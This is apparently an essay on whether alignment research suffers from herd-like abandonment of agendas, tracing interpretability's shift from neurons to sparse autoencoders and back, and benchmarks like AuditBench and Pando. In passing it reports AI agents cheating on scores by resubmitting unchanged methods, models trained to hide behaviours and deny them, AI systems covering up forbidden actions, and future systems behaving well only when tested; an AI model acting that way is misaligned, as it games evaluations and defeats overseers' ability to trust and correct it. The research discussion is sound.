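Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have tested their methods against one another for years, and opinion about those methods has shifted more than once. A language model contains a very large number of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, as the model processes text. Early researchers hoped to understand networks by finding what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in a model that classifies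 images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them. They did so by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum

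x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is currently active. There are typically many more features than neurons. Training pushes the sum to match x closely while keeping almost every f at zero, so that a researcher can read the few active features instead of the tangled neurons.

Tests at the time favoured this approach. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable even by the most generous measure. In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on one of its commercial models.

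The next tests measured practical usefulness. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder's features. DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

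In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had made a broader change over the previous year, from trying to reverse-engineer networks to what they called pragmatic interpretability. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), this means applying lightweight tools to concrete safety problems and checking progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems researchers ultimately care about.

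Other researchers kept using sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described them as a valuable tool. By December, though, Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons, including the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the worry that reading a model's outputs will catch less misbehaviour in future. These are reasons to want different results sooner, but they aren't evidence that the older agenda was failing, so an observer would be wrong to treat the shift as a bad result for that agenda.

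Meanwhile, interest in individual neurons had revived. Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. He and Chris Olah found the circuit used to introduce the idea in 2019, and he never saw another like it. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative.

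In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which could then distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

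One neuron helps explain the disagreement between the old results and the new ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that this neuron pushes a model towards the word "John" both when a question is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated functions if we look only at what makes it fire, but it contributes the same thing to the output in both cases. Judging neurons by what they contribute, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

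The new verdict isn't settled either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token, or piece of text, to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models therefore look tidier by share but harder to understand by number.

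Several well-known researchers were also unconvinced by Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

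On practical tasks, neurons have much the same weakness as sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons are about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

This history resembles the failure Zollman describes, except that the early verdict on neurons didn't come from an unlucky sample. Widely read early results were discouraging, and much of a small field turned away from an option that may have been good all along. In the bandit model, mistakes come from small samples, so enough further trials would correct them. But rating another million neurons by the methods of 2023 would only have confirmed the low score more precisely. Between the 1.7% and the 90% results, researchers changed the models, the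 tools and the definition of a single job, and Cammarata himself warns that the exact figure depends on the thresholds chosen.

Sparse communication protects a community from bad luck in the data, but much less from a misleading test that everybody uses. It could help if researchers who hadn't read the discouraging results invented a better test, but Zollman's model doesn't include that mechanism.

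Neurons also remained an option, because some researchers kept studying them throughout. Tigges and colleagues cite such studies from 2021 through 2026. This would count as a Zollman failure only if neurons were the better choice, and no one has shown that they are.

The case does support the claim that agendas are harder to compare than methods. It was fairly easy to show that classifiers beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. That comparison couldn't settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful for understanding a network, let alone whether understanding networks will make AI safer. People who want a complete account of a network and people who want progress on a proxy task also disagree about what counts as success, so until they agree, there is no single gap between their agendas to measure.

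### Systems that nobody has built

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists core problems of alignment and counts the agendas that address each one. Twenty-six agendas address the problem that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could fool its human supervisors. Thirteen address the problem that it could hack the software that supervises it. Researchers ultimately need to know whether their solutions work on a superintelligence, but they can't test this because none exists.

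Sparse communication can prevent more failures when n is small, but it can't help when n is zero. With empty batches, there are no results to share, whether unlucky or informative, so every credence stays where it started and every network does equally badly.

Researchers work with substitutes instead, such as current models or models trained to misbehave. How much they can learn from a substitute depends on the probability, q, that it would rank two agendas the same way as the future system. Suppose a researcher starts undecided and then learns for certain which agenda works better on today's models. Her credence that this agenda will also work better on the future system should be q. If q is 0.6, further experiments on today's models won't raise her credence above 0.6.

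This also limits what any communication network can achieve. If a community settles on the agenda that is better for today's models with probability r, it has picked the one that is better for the future system with probability

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

In Zollman's simulations of ten researchers, r was about 0.89 in the complete network and 0.97 in the cycle. If q is 0.6, the complete network would pick the right agenda for the future system 57.8% of the time and the cycle 59.4%. The cycle's lead shrinks from 8 points to 1.6 because the formula multiplies the difference in r by 2q − 1. The lead disappears when q is 0.5 and reverses below that, because the community that learns more reliably about today's models is then more likely to choose the wrong agenda for later ones.

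Nobody knows q, and it may differ between agendas. It could be low for chain-of-thought monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring might be the best available method for one generation of models and fail for a later one. In Frey and Šešelja's simulations, the better theory stays better and its lead grows, so the question gets easier for a community that waits, but alignment researchers can't count on that.

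There are also reasons to expect a higher q, at least in the near term. Each new generation of AI systems lets researchers check whether results from the last one still hold. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions AI systems that directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigating such cases can show which methods would have caught a real problem.

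An alignment method that has worked on five generations of AI systems in a row will probably work on the sixth. But a ranking of methods could hold for a long time and then change abruptly, for instance when a system becomes capable enough to recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Earlier results would give little warning, because they would all come from systems that couldn't yet do this.

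Some theoretical agendas try to compensate for the lack of data with proofs. A theorem about every system that meets certain conditions also covers systems that nobody has built. The bandit model doesn't fit this kind of work, because valid proofs can't mislead a community the way an unlucky run of experimental results can. But future systems may not meet the theorem's conditions, and experiments on present systems can offer only indirect evidence about whether they will.

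### What researchers think of the options

Without direct evidence, one could ask researchers how promising they find each agenda. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk (here meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment) surveyed the attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who consented, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field.

Respondents could pick up to three of 14 areas they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, placing it tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, and US-China relations were among the most popular choices.

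The survey responses provide almost no evidence about which alignment agendas are more promising. The list treated all technical work as a single area, and respondents were choosing where extra resources would do the most good. A respondent might have left out technical research because it already has enough money, or because good researchers are scarcer than funds.

Respondents also said how much effort should go into various risks. For the risk of AI systems seizing control, their answers depended on how soon they expected AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs. Those who gave a 50% chance of it by 2032 leaned towards more effort, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. This split is about timing, so evidence about which agenda works wouldn't necessarily remove it.

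The sample is also selective. Critics objected that the organisers had chosen invitees partly for a shared outlook, and that the reading list had included prominent memos in favour of preventing people from using AI to seize power, which became the respondents' top priority. An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards concern about existential risk but thought the memos had influenced the answers less than the critics supposed. Either way, the 59 respondents attended the same meeting and read the same memos, so their answers aren't independent.

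To estimate anything like a payoff gap, a survey would have to name specific agendas, ask for the probability that each would work on a given kind of system, and reach researchers who don't attend such meetings. Even then, two agendas with the same average rating might not be equally good.

### Equally good, or merely unknown

A researcher may give two agendas the same chance of success because she knows a lot about both or because she knows nothing about either. The 2010 version of the model can represent this difference. Suppose a veteran has α = β = 1,000 for each of two options, as if she had seen 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures of each, while a newcomer has α = β = 1 for each. Both estimate every success rate at 0.5, but the veteran expects the true rates to be only about 1 percentage point apart, while the newcomer expects a difference of about 33 points.

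The payoff gap depends on the agendas themselves, so it can be large even when credences are near 0.5. Only the veteran has reason to think she faces the kind of problem on which sparse communication helps, and she also has the least to lose from a wrong choice. The newcomer probably faces an easy problem if she can run informative trials. For example, if projects succeed 80% of the time in the better agenda and 50% in its rival, eight projects in the better one would produce four or fewer successes only about 6% of the time.

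Alignment researchers are much closer to the newcomer's position when they compare whole agendas, so their long disagreements are poor evidence that the gap between the agendas is small. A more informative test would help them more than a different pattern of communication.

Pessimists have a separate reason to expect a small gap. If hardly any agenda would work on a superintelligence, most success rates are close to zero and differ little from each other. Researchers would need nearly 1,200 trials of each agenda to distinguish a 2% chance of success from a 1% chance by two standard errors. That would be hard learning in Zollman's sense, but only if somebody could run the trials.

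## How many independent researchers face each alignment question

For learning to be hard, the community must also be small, since sparse communication gains at most about one percentage point with 100 researchers. Far more than 100 people work on alignment, but most of them never face the same question.

### Head counts

About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 did in 2025. Technical AI safety is slightly broader than alignment research, since it includes work such as AI security. Both figures are sums of rough guesses. The 2025 figure comes from a list of about 70 organisations, compiled with web searches and an AI research tool. The guess for each organisation is based on its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

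The count leaves out people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, including many academics and members of some Chinese groups. It can also undercount the organisations it does cover. It lists ten researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the centre put the number at about 18. The true total for 2025 could plausibly be 900 or even 1,200.

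There seems to be no newer head count. The field is growing by around 20% a year, according to *Methodology*, a page of the annual Shallow Review. At that rate, the count of 600 would rise to about 720 in 2026.

The head count may miss many people who publish safety research at conferences. ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, or 8.3% of all their papers. A language model identified these from titles and abstracts, so the count is approximate. Of the 954 with retrievable full text, only 150 had a verified link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Even if the search missed some links, most of these papers came from elsewhere.

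Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time staff working on individual agendas. The last column of the table below gives the earlier ceiling on the failure rate, 1/(N − 1) with the correction for very small groups, where N is the agenda's estimated staff.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Ceiling on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 0.5–1% |
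| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 1–2% |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 1–11% |
| Control (getting useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert safety measures) | 5–50 | 2–23% |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | 11–69% |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents) | 3 | 38% |

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The same person can appear under several agendas, so the estimates don't add up to a total for the field.

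### Who belongs in N

Only researchers who choose between the same options count towards N, so N is usually smaller than the whole field. Someone working on a theory of concepts is unlikely to spend next year testing chain-of-thought monitors, whatever the results so far.

An agenda's staff is too narrow a group, because those people have already chosen the agenda. When interpretability researchers were deciding between neurons and sparse autoencoders, the relevant group included people on both sides and anyone else who might have joined them. It did not include everyone with an opinion, because optimists in the model keep an option under consideration by testing it, and some people lack the computing power or access to AI models that a test requires.

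Suppose first that the whole field chooses between two broad agendas. With N = 600, the ceiling is 1/599, so sparse communication could prevent a failure in at most about 0.17% of such choices. The flaws in the head count hardly matter here, because the ceiling would be only 0.33% even with 300 people.

Suppose ten specialists are choosing between two ways of training a lie detector. They would fail at most 11% of the time, and on a hard enough question they would come close to that rate if they shared everything. In a cycle, they would fail about 3% of the time.

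A large field may contain many such groups. Suppose 600 researchers formed 60 separate groups of ten, each with a hard question on which the newer method was better. Six or seven groups would wrongly abandon that method under full sharing, and about two would if their members communicated in a cycle. So a large field could still benefit from sparse communication, depending partly on how finely it divides its questions, which nobody has measured.

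Very small groups, however, gain nothing from sparse communication. A ring of three is already a complete network, so researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda can't adopt a sparser one unless somebody drops out of contact.

The ceiling assumes that researchers update correctly on sound data, that anyone who favours an option can test it, and that starting credences are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last assumption matters most for the whole field, because it implies that the most optimistic of 600 researchers starts with a credence of about 0.998 on average. If none of the 600 started above 0.9, the ceiling would be at least 11%, no better than for the ten specialists.

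### Fewer opinions than people

Researchers who share an employer, a mentor or a funder may not have independent opinions about what to work on. Suppose the ten specialists are two teams of four and two people working alone, and each team agrees on one method. Then there are only four independent opinions, and the ceiling rises from 11% to 29%. The teams still run as many trials as before, but on the hardest questions the extra data behind each decision make little difference.

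The same adjustment matters less for the field as a whole. If each of the 68 or so active organisations in the 2025 count made one decision, the ceiling would be about 1.5%. That probably overstates the problem, since a large company has several safety teams with different agendas.

Funders could reduce the number further. A researcher who still believes in an agenda can't keep testing it if the only funder willing to support it stops believing in it. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at three major conferences from 2019 to 2026, 120 (5%) credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Ten credit the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. The 120 papers are about a fifth of those with a known link to the dedicated safety community. One funder's change of mind could therefore end an agenda that depends on independent nonprofits, while work at companies and universities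 would probably survive.

Mentors have a similar influence on newcomers. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects projects and mentor streams from four programmes that train new researchers, and describes each project as a bet. A fellow who joins a mentor's project adds labour to that bet. She may form her own view later, but at first she and her mentor count as one opinion. This could affect a good deal of research, because MATS, one of the four programmes, leads the conference count with 48 papers, ahead of Google DeepMind with 42.

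Over 300 researchers attended a two-day meeting in December 2025, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. When researchers exchange results at such a meeting, they make the network denser without changing N. They reduce the number of independent opinions only if they also adopt each other's views on what is promising.

### Outsiders and newcomers

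Including the academics missing from the head count could raise N, but more for some topics than for others. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 conference papers and control for only nine. Control researchers publish much of their work outside these conferences, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, an interpretability question probably has many potential testers outside the dedicated organisations, while a control question may have few. Outsiders count towards N only if they and the specialists read each other's results.

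The model assumes fixed membership, but a growing group can correct some mistakes because newcomers may retest a method it has abandoned. Suppose ten specialists have just given up on the better method, and the shared evidence has lowered the most optimistic one's credence in it from 0.91 to 0.5. A newcomer who reads the same evidence will test the method only if she started above 0.91, which has a 9% chance if starting credences are evenly spread. At 20% growth, the group gains two newcomers in the first year, so there is about a 17% chance that at least one of them reopens the question. The chance is much smaller if the newcomers learned their opinions from the people who gave up.

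### AI agents as researchers

AI agents now do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score runs from 0 (no improvement on the weak model) to 1 (matching a strong model trained on the correct answers).

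Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at about $22 an hour, including computing costs. Arb Research had estimated that 2 to 20 people worked on this agenda full-time, so nine agents are a large addition to its workforce.

Copies of one model add much less to N than the same number of independent researchers would. Suppose that nine copies start with the same credence in a new method and share every result. They will always agree, so they behave like one researcher with nine times the data. If their shared starting credence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, they give up on a better method up to 69% of the time on a hard question, just as a single isolated researcher does. Nine people who share everything but start with independent credences give up on it at most about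 12% of the time.

In the model, copies increase the batch size n and leave N almost unchanged. A larger n can still be very valuable, because enough data make a hard question easy. In the earlier example of two agendas with a ten-point gap and four projects per batch, g²n was 0.04. In another experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) paid human researchers $150 an hour, which would buy about seven hours of agent time at $22 an hour. If an hour of agent time produced as much evidence as an hour of human time, g²n would rise to about 0.27, well above the 0.1 at which the cycle's lead had already fallen below two points.

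However, more trials don't correct for a misleading test. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' best methods to a production model, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Agents can also distort the data. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. In some of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score from random variation.

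Real copies differ somewhat, because chance leads them to try different things. Wen and colleagues measured this variety by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and calculating the entropy of the mix, a standard measure of variety. For nine agents, it ranges from 0 if all work in one family to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each works in a different one. Agents that chose for themselves soon concentrated on a few families, such as having a model train on its own answers. A second team, whose agents each began with a different research direction, stayed varied, improved faster and ended with a higher score.

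This compared only one team with another, so luck may account for some of the difference. But the result suggests that agents can share findings and code without losing variety if they start in different directions. An assigned direction has roughly the same effect as a high starting credence in the model, because it leads someone to test an option that the others would have passed over.

The later experiment seems at first to show the opposite. Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents tried between 44 and 221 training methods per failure, and the best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers contributed 30 ideas. They spent up to eight hours on each but couldn't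 revise them after seeing results. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average, and runs that started from a human idea did no better.

But each of those runs started from a single human idea, whereas each agent in the successful team on weak-to-strong supervision started from a different one. A single idea changes where a run begins but doesn't make the agents' starting points more varied. The teams working on the ten failures also began by reading a survey of earlier methods, which may already have given them several directions to try.

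## Whether alignment researchers behave like the agents in the model

Zollman's result depends on how the agents behave, as well as on the problem being hard and the community small. The agents learn about an option only by working on it, drop it as soon as the evidence turns against it, and share only their results. Alignment researchers differ from the agents in all three respects, though much more on some research agendas than on others.

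### Testing rival methods on the same models

Researchers test some alignment methods directly against each other. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model to have a hidden behaviour and not admit it. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and trained four models to have each one, using different training for each model. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at what it was hiding. The agent could use either ordinary conversation alone or conversation plus one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 896 investigations per set-up.

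The tools came from rival approaches. Black-box tools work only with a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internal activity. The table gives the three best results and three others for comparison.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Type | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
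| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of earlier automated audits | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Dislike of the method is unlikely to explain this, since Ewart had co-written an early paper on sparse autoencoders for language models.

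A run with one tool still gives no information about another, so the benchmark doesn't remove the strict trade-off. But it makes tools easy to compare, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the agent. Anyone who invents a tool can run competing tools alongside it, and work on a popular method then keeps producing data on unpopular ones.

In the bandit model, even occasional comparisons would let a community recover after wrongly rejecting the better option. Suppose, at Zollman's original settings, that ten researchers who share everything have all turned against a new option that is in fact better, with credences of 0.4. Without comparisons, they would never return to it. If one in ten of their projects on the old option includes a batch on the new one for comparison, the community gets about one informative batch per round. Each batch adds 0.008 to everyone's log-odds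 on average, so gaining the 0.41 they need to get back to even odds takes about 50 rounds on average.

Results on one method can also bear directly on another. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models explained their decisions honestly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited the wrong rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. When the explanations were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive a decision is to each input raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders again gave no reliable benefit.

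Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. For an agent that makes the best use of its evidence, the gain in accuracy is at most

√(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision, beyond what the agent already has. If the explanation gives away the whole rule, I is zero and the tool is useless. The value of looking inside a model therefore depends on how far one can trust what the model writes. When Google's researchers saw a model stop mentioning its shortcuts, they learned something discouraging about chain-of-thought monitoring that was also a reason to invest in its rivals. No result with the old drug could do that in Zollman's model.

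Other agendas have no such shared test. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents worked on ten alignment failures with public benchmarks, contrast those failures with problems like scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. AuditBench also can't test a mathematical theory of agents. For agendas like these, the strict trade-off holds fairly well, because outsiders learn how the work is going mainly from the few people who do it. But these agendas also have the fewest experimental results, so there is little unlucky data to share.

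A researcher whose method loses a shared test can still reasonably continue with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, acknowledges that black-box methods perform well but argues that they don't show why a safeguard failed or how to repair it. It adds that relying on them alone would discourage research into how models work. Someone who accepts this argument can see a black-box tool outperform their own method today and still expect the white-box agenda to matter more in the long run.

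### Schools, employers and funders

Researchers who think this way resemble Zollman's stubborn agents, and their stubbornness keeps an agenda from being abandoned after a run of bad luck. If enough of them work on rival agendas, sparse communication does little more to keep the field from settling on one too early.

Separate employers have a similar effect. Google DeepMind published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders, yet Anthropic's researchers kept using the method. An annual review of the field still listed 44 papers and posts on sparse coding for 2025, more than for almost any other agenda. Agents in Zollman's complete network also disagree for a while, but alignment researchers still disagreed after prominent results against the method became public.

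People who attend the same meetings also disagree widely. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. One commenter on the survey named five schools of thought outside the organisers' own circle, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

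However, one critic of how the survey's organisers selected and briefed respondents called the process an echo chamber, and guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Nobody compared answers from before and after the reading, so the size of the memos' effect on the answers is unknown.

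Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more broadly that the field is insular. Many researchers outside AI companies depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives high priority to existential risk. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (also Transformer's main funder), had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Researchers, funders and company staff often work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends or partners.

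In such a setting, an agenda can grow because prominent people endorse it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked that university researchers had joined in because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. These are opinions from people close to the field, and Transformer offers no data on how researchers chose. An endorsed agenda can also lose support, as Google DeepMind's change of direction showed.

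If nobody prominent recommends a method, it may never get a first test, and sparse communication can't help because there are no results to share or withhold. Reducing communication within a group also won't correct a bias that all its members share, though more contact with sceptics might. For example, a paper quoted in Transformer argues that a small, close-knit group writes most of the studies on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, and may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

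Chen and colleagues tested AI agents that had no separate schools, since all were copies of one model and had read the same literature. The agents usually converged on a single training method for each failure. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98% of the proposals were to train the model on better answers that it had written itself. Yet on two failures the agents switched methods when another one did better. Teams that explored more widely did not score higher, and starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help either. That weakens the case for assigned diversity from the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues. But these agents could train and score a model in well under a day, which makes learning far easier than in the cases where Zollman's model favours diversity.

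Employers and schools of thought probably protect the large agendas well from being abandoned. Interpretability has supporters at several companies and many universities, so it is hard to imagine them all stopping at once. A theoretical agenda with three researchers and one willing funder lacks that protection, but sparser communication couldn't provide it either.

### Evidence and repeated opinions

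Zollman's agents exchange results but ignore each other's opinions. Alignment researchers exchange both results and opinions, which changes the reason for limiting communication.

Suppose one experiment shifts the odds against a method by a factor of 1.5. A researcher who starts undecided and reads it ends up with a credence of 0.40 in the method. Suppose instead that she hasn't read it, and ten colleagues who have read it each tell her they doubt the method. If she treats each opinion as a separate finding, her odds against the method rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and her credence falls below 0.02. If she hears from only two colleagues, her odds against it are 2.25 to 1 and her credence is 0.31.

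Sparse communication reduces the damage here too, but it is a poor remedy. In Zollman's model the shared data are misleading, and a researcher can be better off without seeing them. In this example the data are only mildly discouraging, and the error comes from counting them ten times. Once the researcher knows that her colleagues all rely on one experiment, she can return to 0.40 however many of them she talks to. Assaad's simulations, in which sharing bare verdicts did harm and sharing raw evidence helped, suggest the same conclusion.

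The verdict on sparse autoencoders is a mixed example, because the researchers shared their reasons but others may remember only the conclusion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the comparison that gave their negative results along with their decision, so readers could judge the evidence for themselves. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the team's wider change of direction, Nanda (2025) also gave reasons, including a case at Anthropic in which a simple way of steering a model worked better than complex methods. A listener who remembers only that a leading team "gave up on sparse autoencoders" would not know that the team's main test was about detecting harmful requests.

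Three of the four projects with negative findings have overlapping teams. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks. Two of its authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind comparison, and another member of the DeepMind team, Arthur Conmy, worked on AuditBench. Pando has no authors in common with the other three. All four projects collected their own data, so together they are much stronger evidence than one result repeated four times. But researchers who work together may make similar choices about which tasks are fair, so Pando's agreement with the others is especially valuable.

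There is some direct evidence that exchanging raw results helps. Chen and colleagues normally let their five agents read one another's scores and code on a shared forum. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be luck.

Companies also withhold some results, but this doesn't help in the way that sparse communication does in the model. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. In a cycle, a researcher misses results because of her position in the network, so she is as likely to miss good results as bad ones, whereas a company that filters by content biases the results that get published. Suppose a method succeeds 45% of the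 time and its developer publishes every success but only half of the failures. Readers then see successes in 62% of the published trials, and if they don't know about the filter, they will conclude that the method beats a rival with a true rate of 50%. Publishing more trials under the same rule would make them more confident in that conclusion.

### Going back to a dropped agenda

Researchers can return to a line of research they have dropped, as the revival of interest in neurons shows. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders around 2023, partly because single neurons responded to unrelated inputs. According to Shone and Dunlap, concepts also seemed to take a different form in each layer, and a single fact seemed to be spread over many neurons.

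The return took about three years. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. The Goodfire and Anthropic studies followed in the autumn. Shone and Dunlap retested all three observations and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are indeed spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a researcher can still interpret them.

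Part of the new evidence came from people who weren't studying neurons. Cammarata had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. Other engineers later changed the design of such networks so that deep layers would learn better. When Cammarata retrained the model with these changes, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A community stays in Zollman's trap only if all information about an option comes from people who choose to work on it. Here, ordinary progress in machine learning had unintentionally improved the abandoned option.

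The written record helped as well. Cammarata now attributes most of the apparent confusion in neurons to how they grow during training, branching from one meaning into related ones. He traces this idea to a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he co-authored. A scientist may find a new explanation in old results, but a bandit agent who has given up on an option would learn nothing more by rereading hers.

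Sparse autoencoders may be getting similar treatment. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were lowering the method's priority "for the moment", and both AuditBench and Pando have tested it since. It again performed poorly, but if someone builds a better version, the same benchmarks could show the improvement within weeks.

These cases are a biased sample, because we hear about the agendas that came back. Nobody keeps a list of good ideas that alignment researchers dropped and forgot, and such a list would be hard to make. Interpretability also has the unusual advantages of many researchers, free models to experiment on, and experiments that take days. If the only three people who understand a mathematical agenda leave, a newcomer might need years to learn enough to restart it. In practice, the agenda could be abandoned permanently, though because of lost expertise rather than shared data.

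### Dense inside, sparse outside

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics collaborate mostly within their own group, so they don't have the single level of communication that advice to increase or reduce communication assumes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, analyses 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It sorts their authors into AI safety, which here includes alignment, and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as bias and unfair decisions. In the co-author network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with about 51% if the same authors had paired up at random.

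The two groups are less divided than this suggests. The published percentages for each group and for the whole network are consistent only if they exclude collaborations with people who work on both topics, who make up 51% of the authors in the network. Co-authorship data also don't include people who read a paper without knowing its authors.

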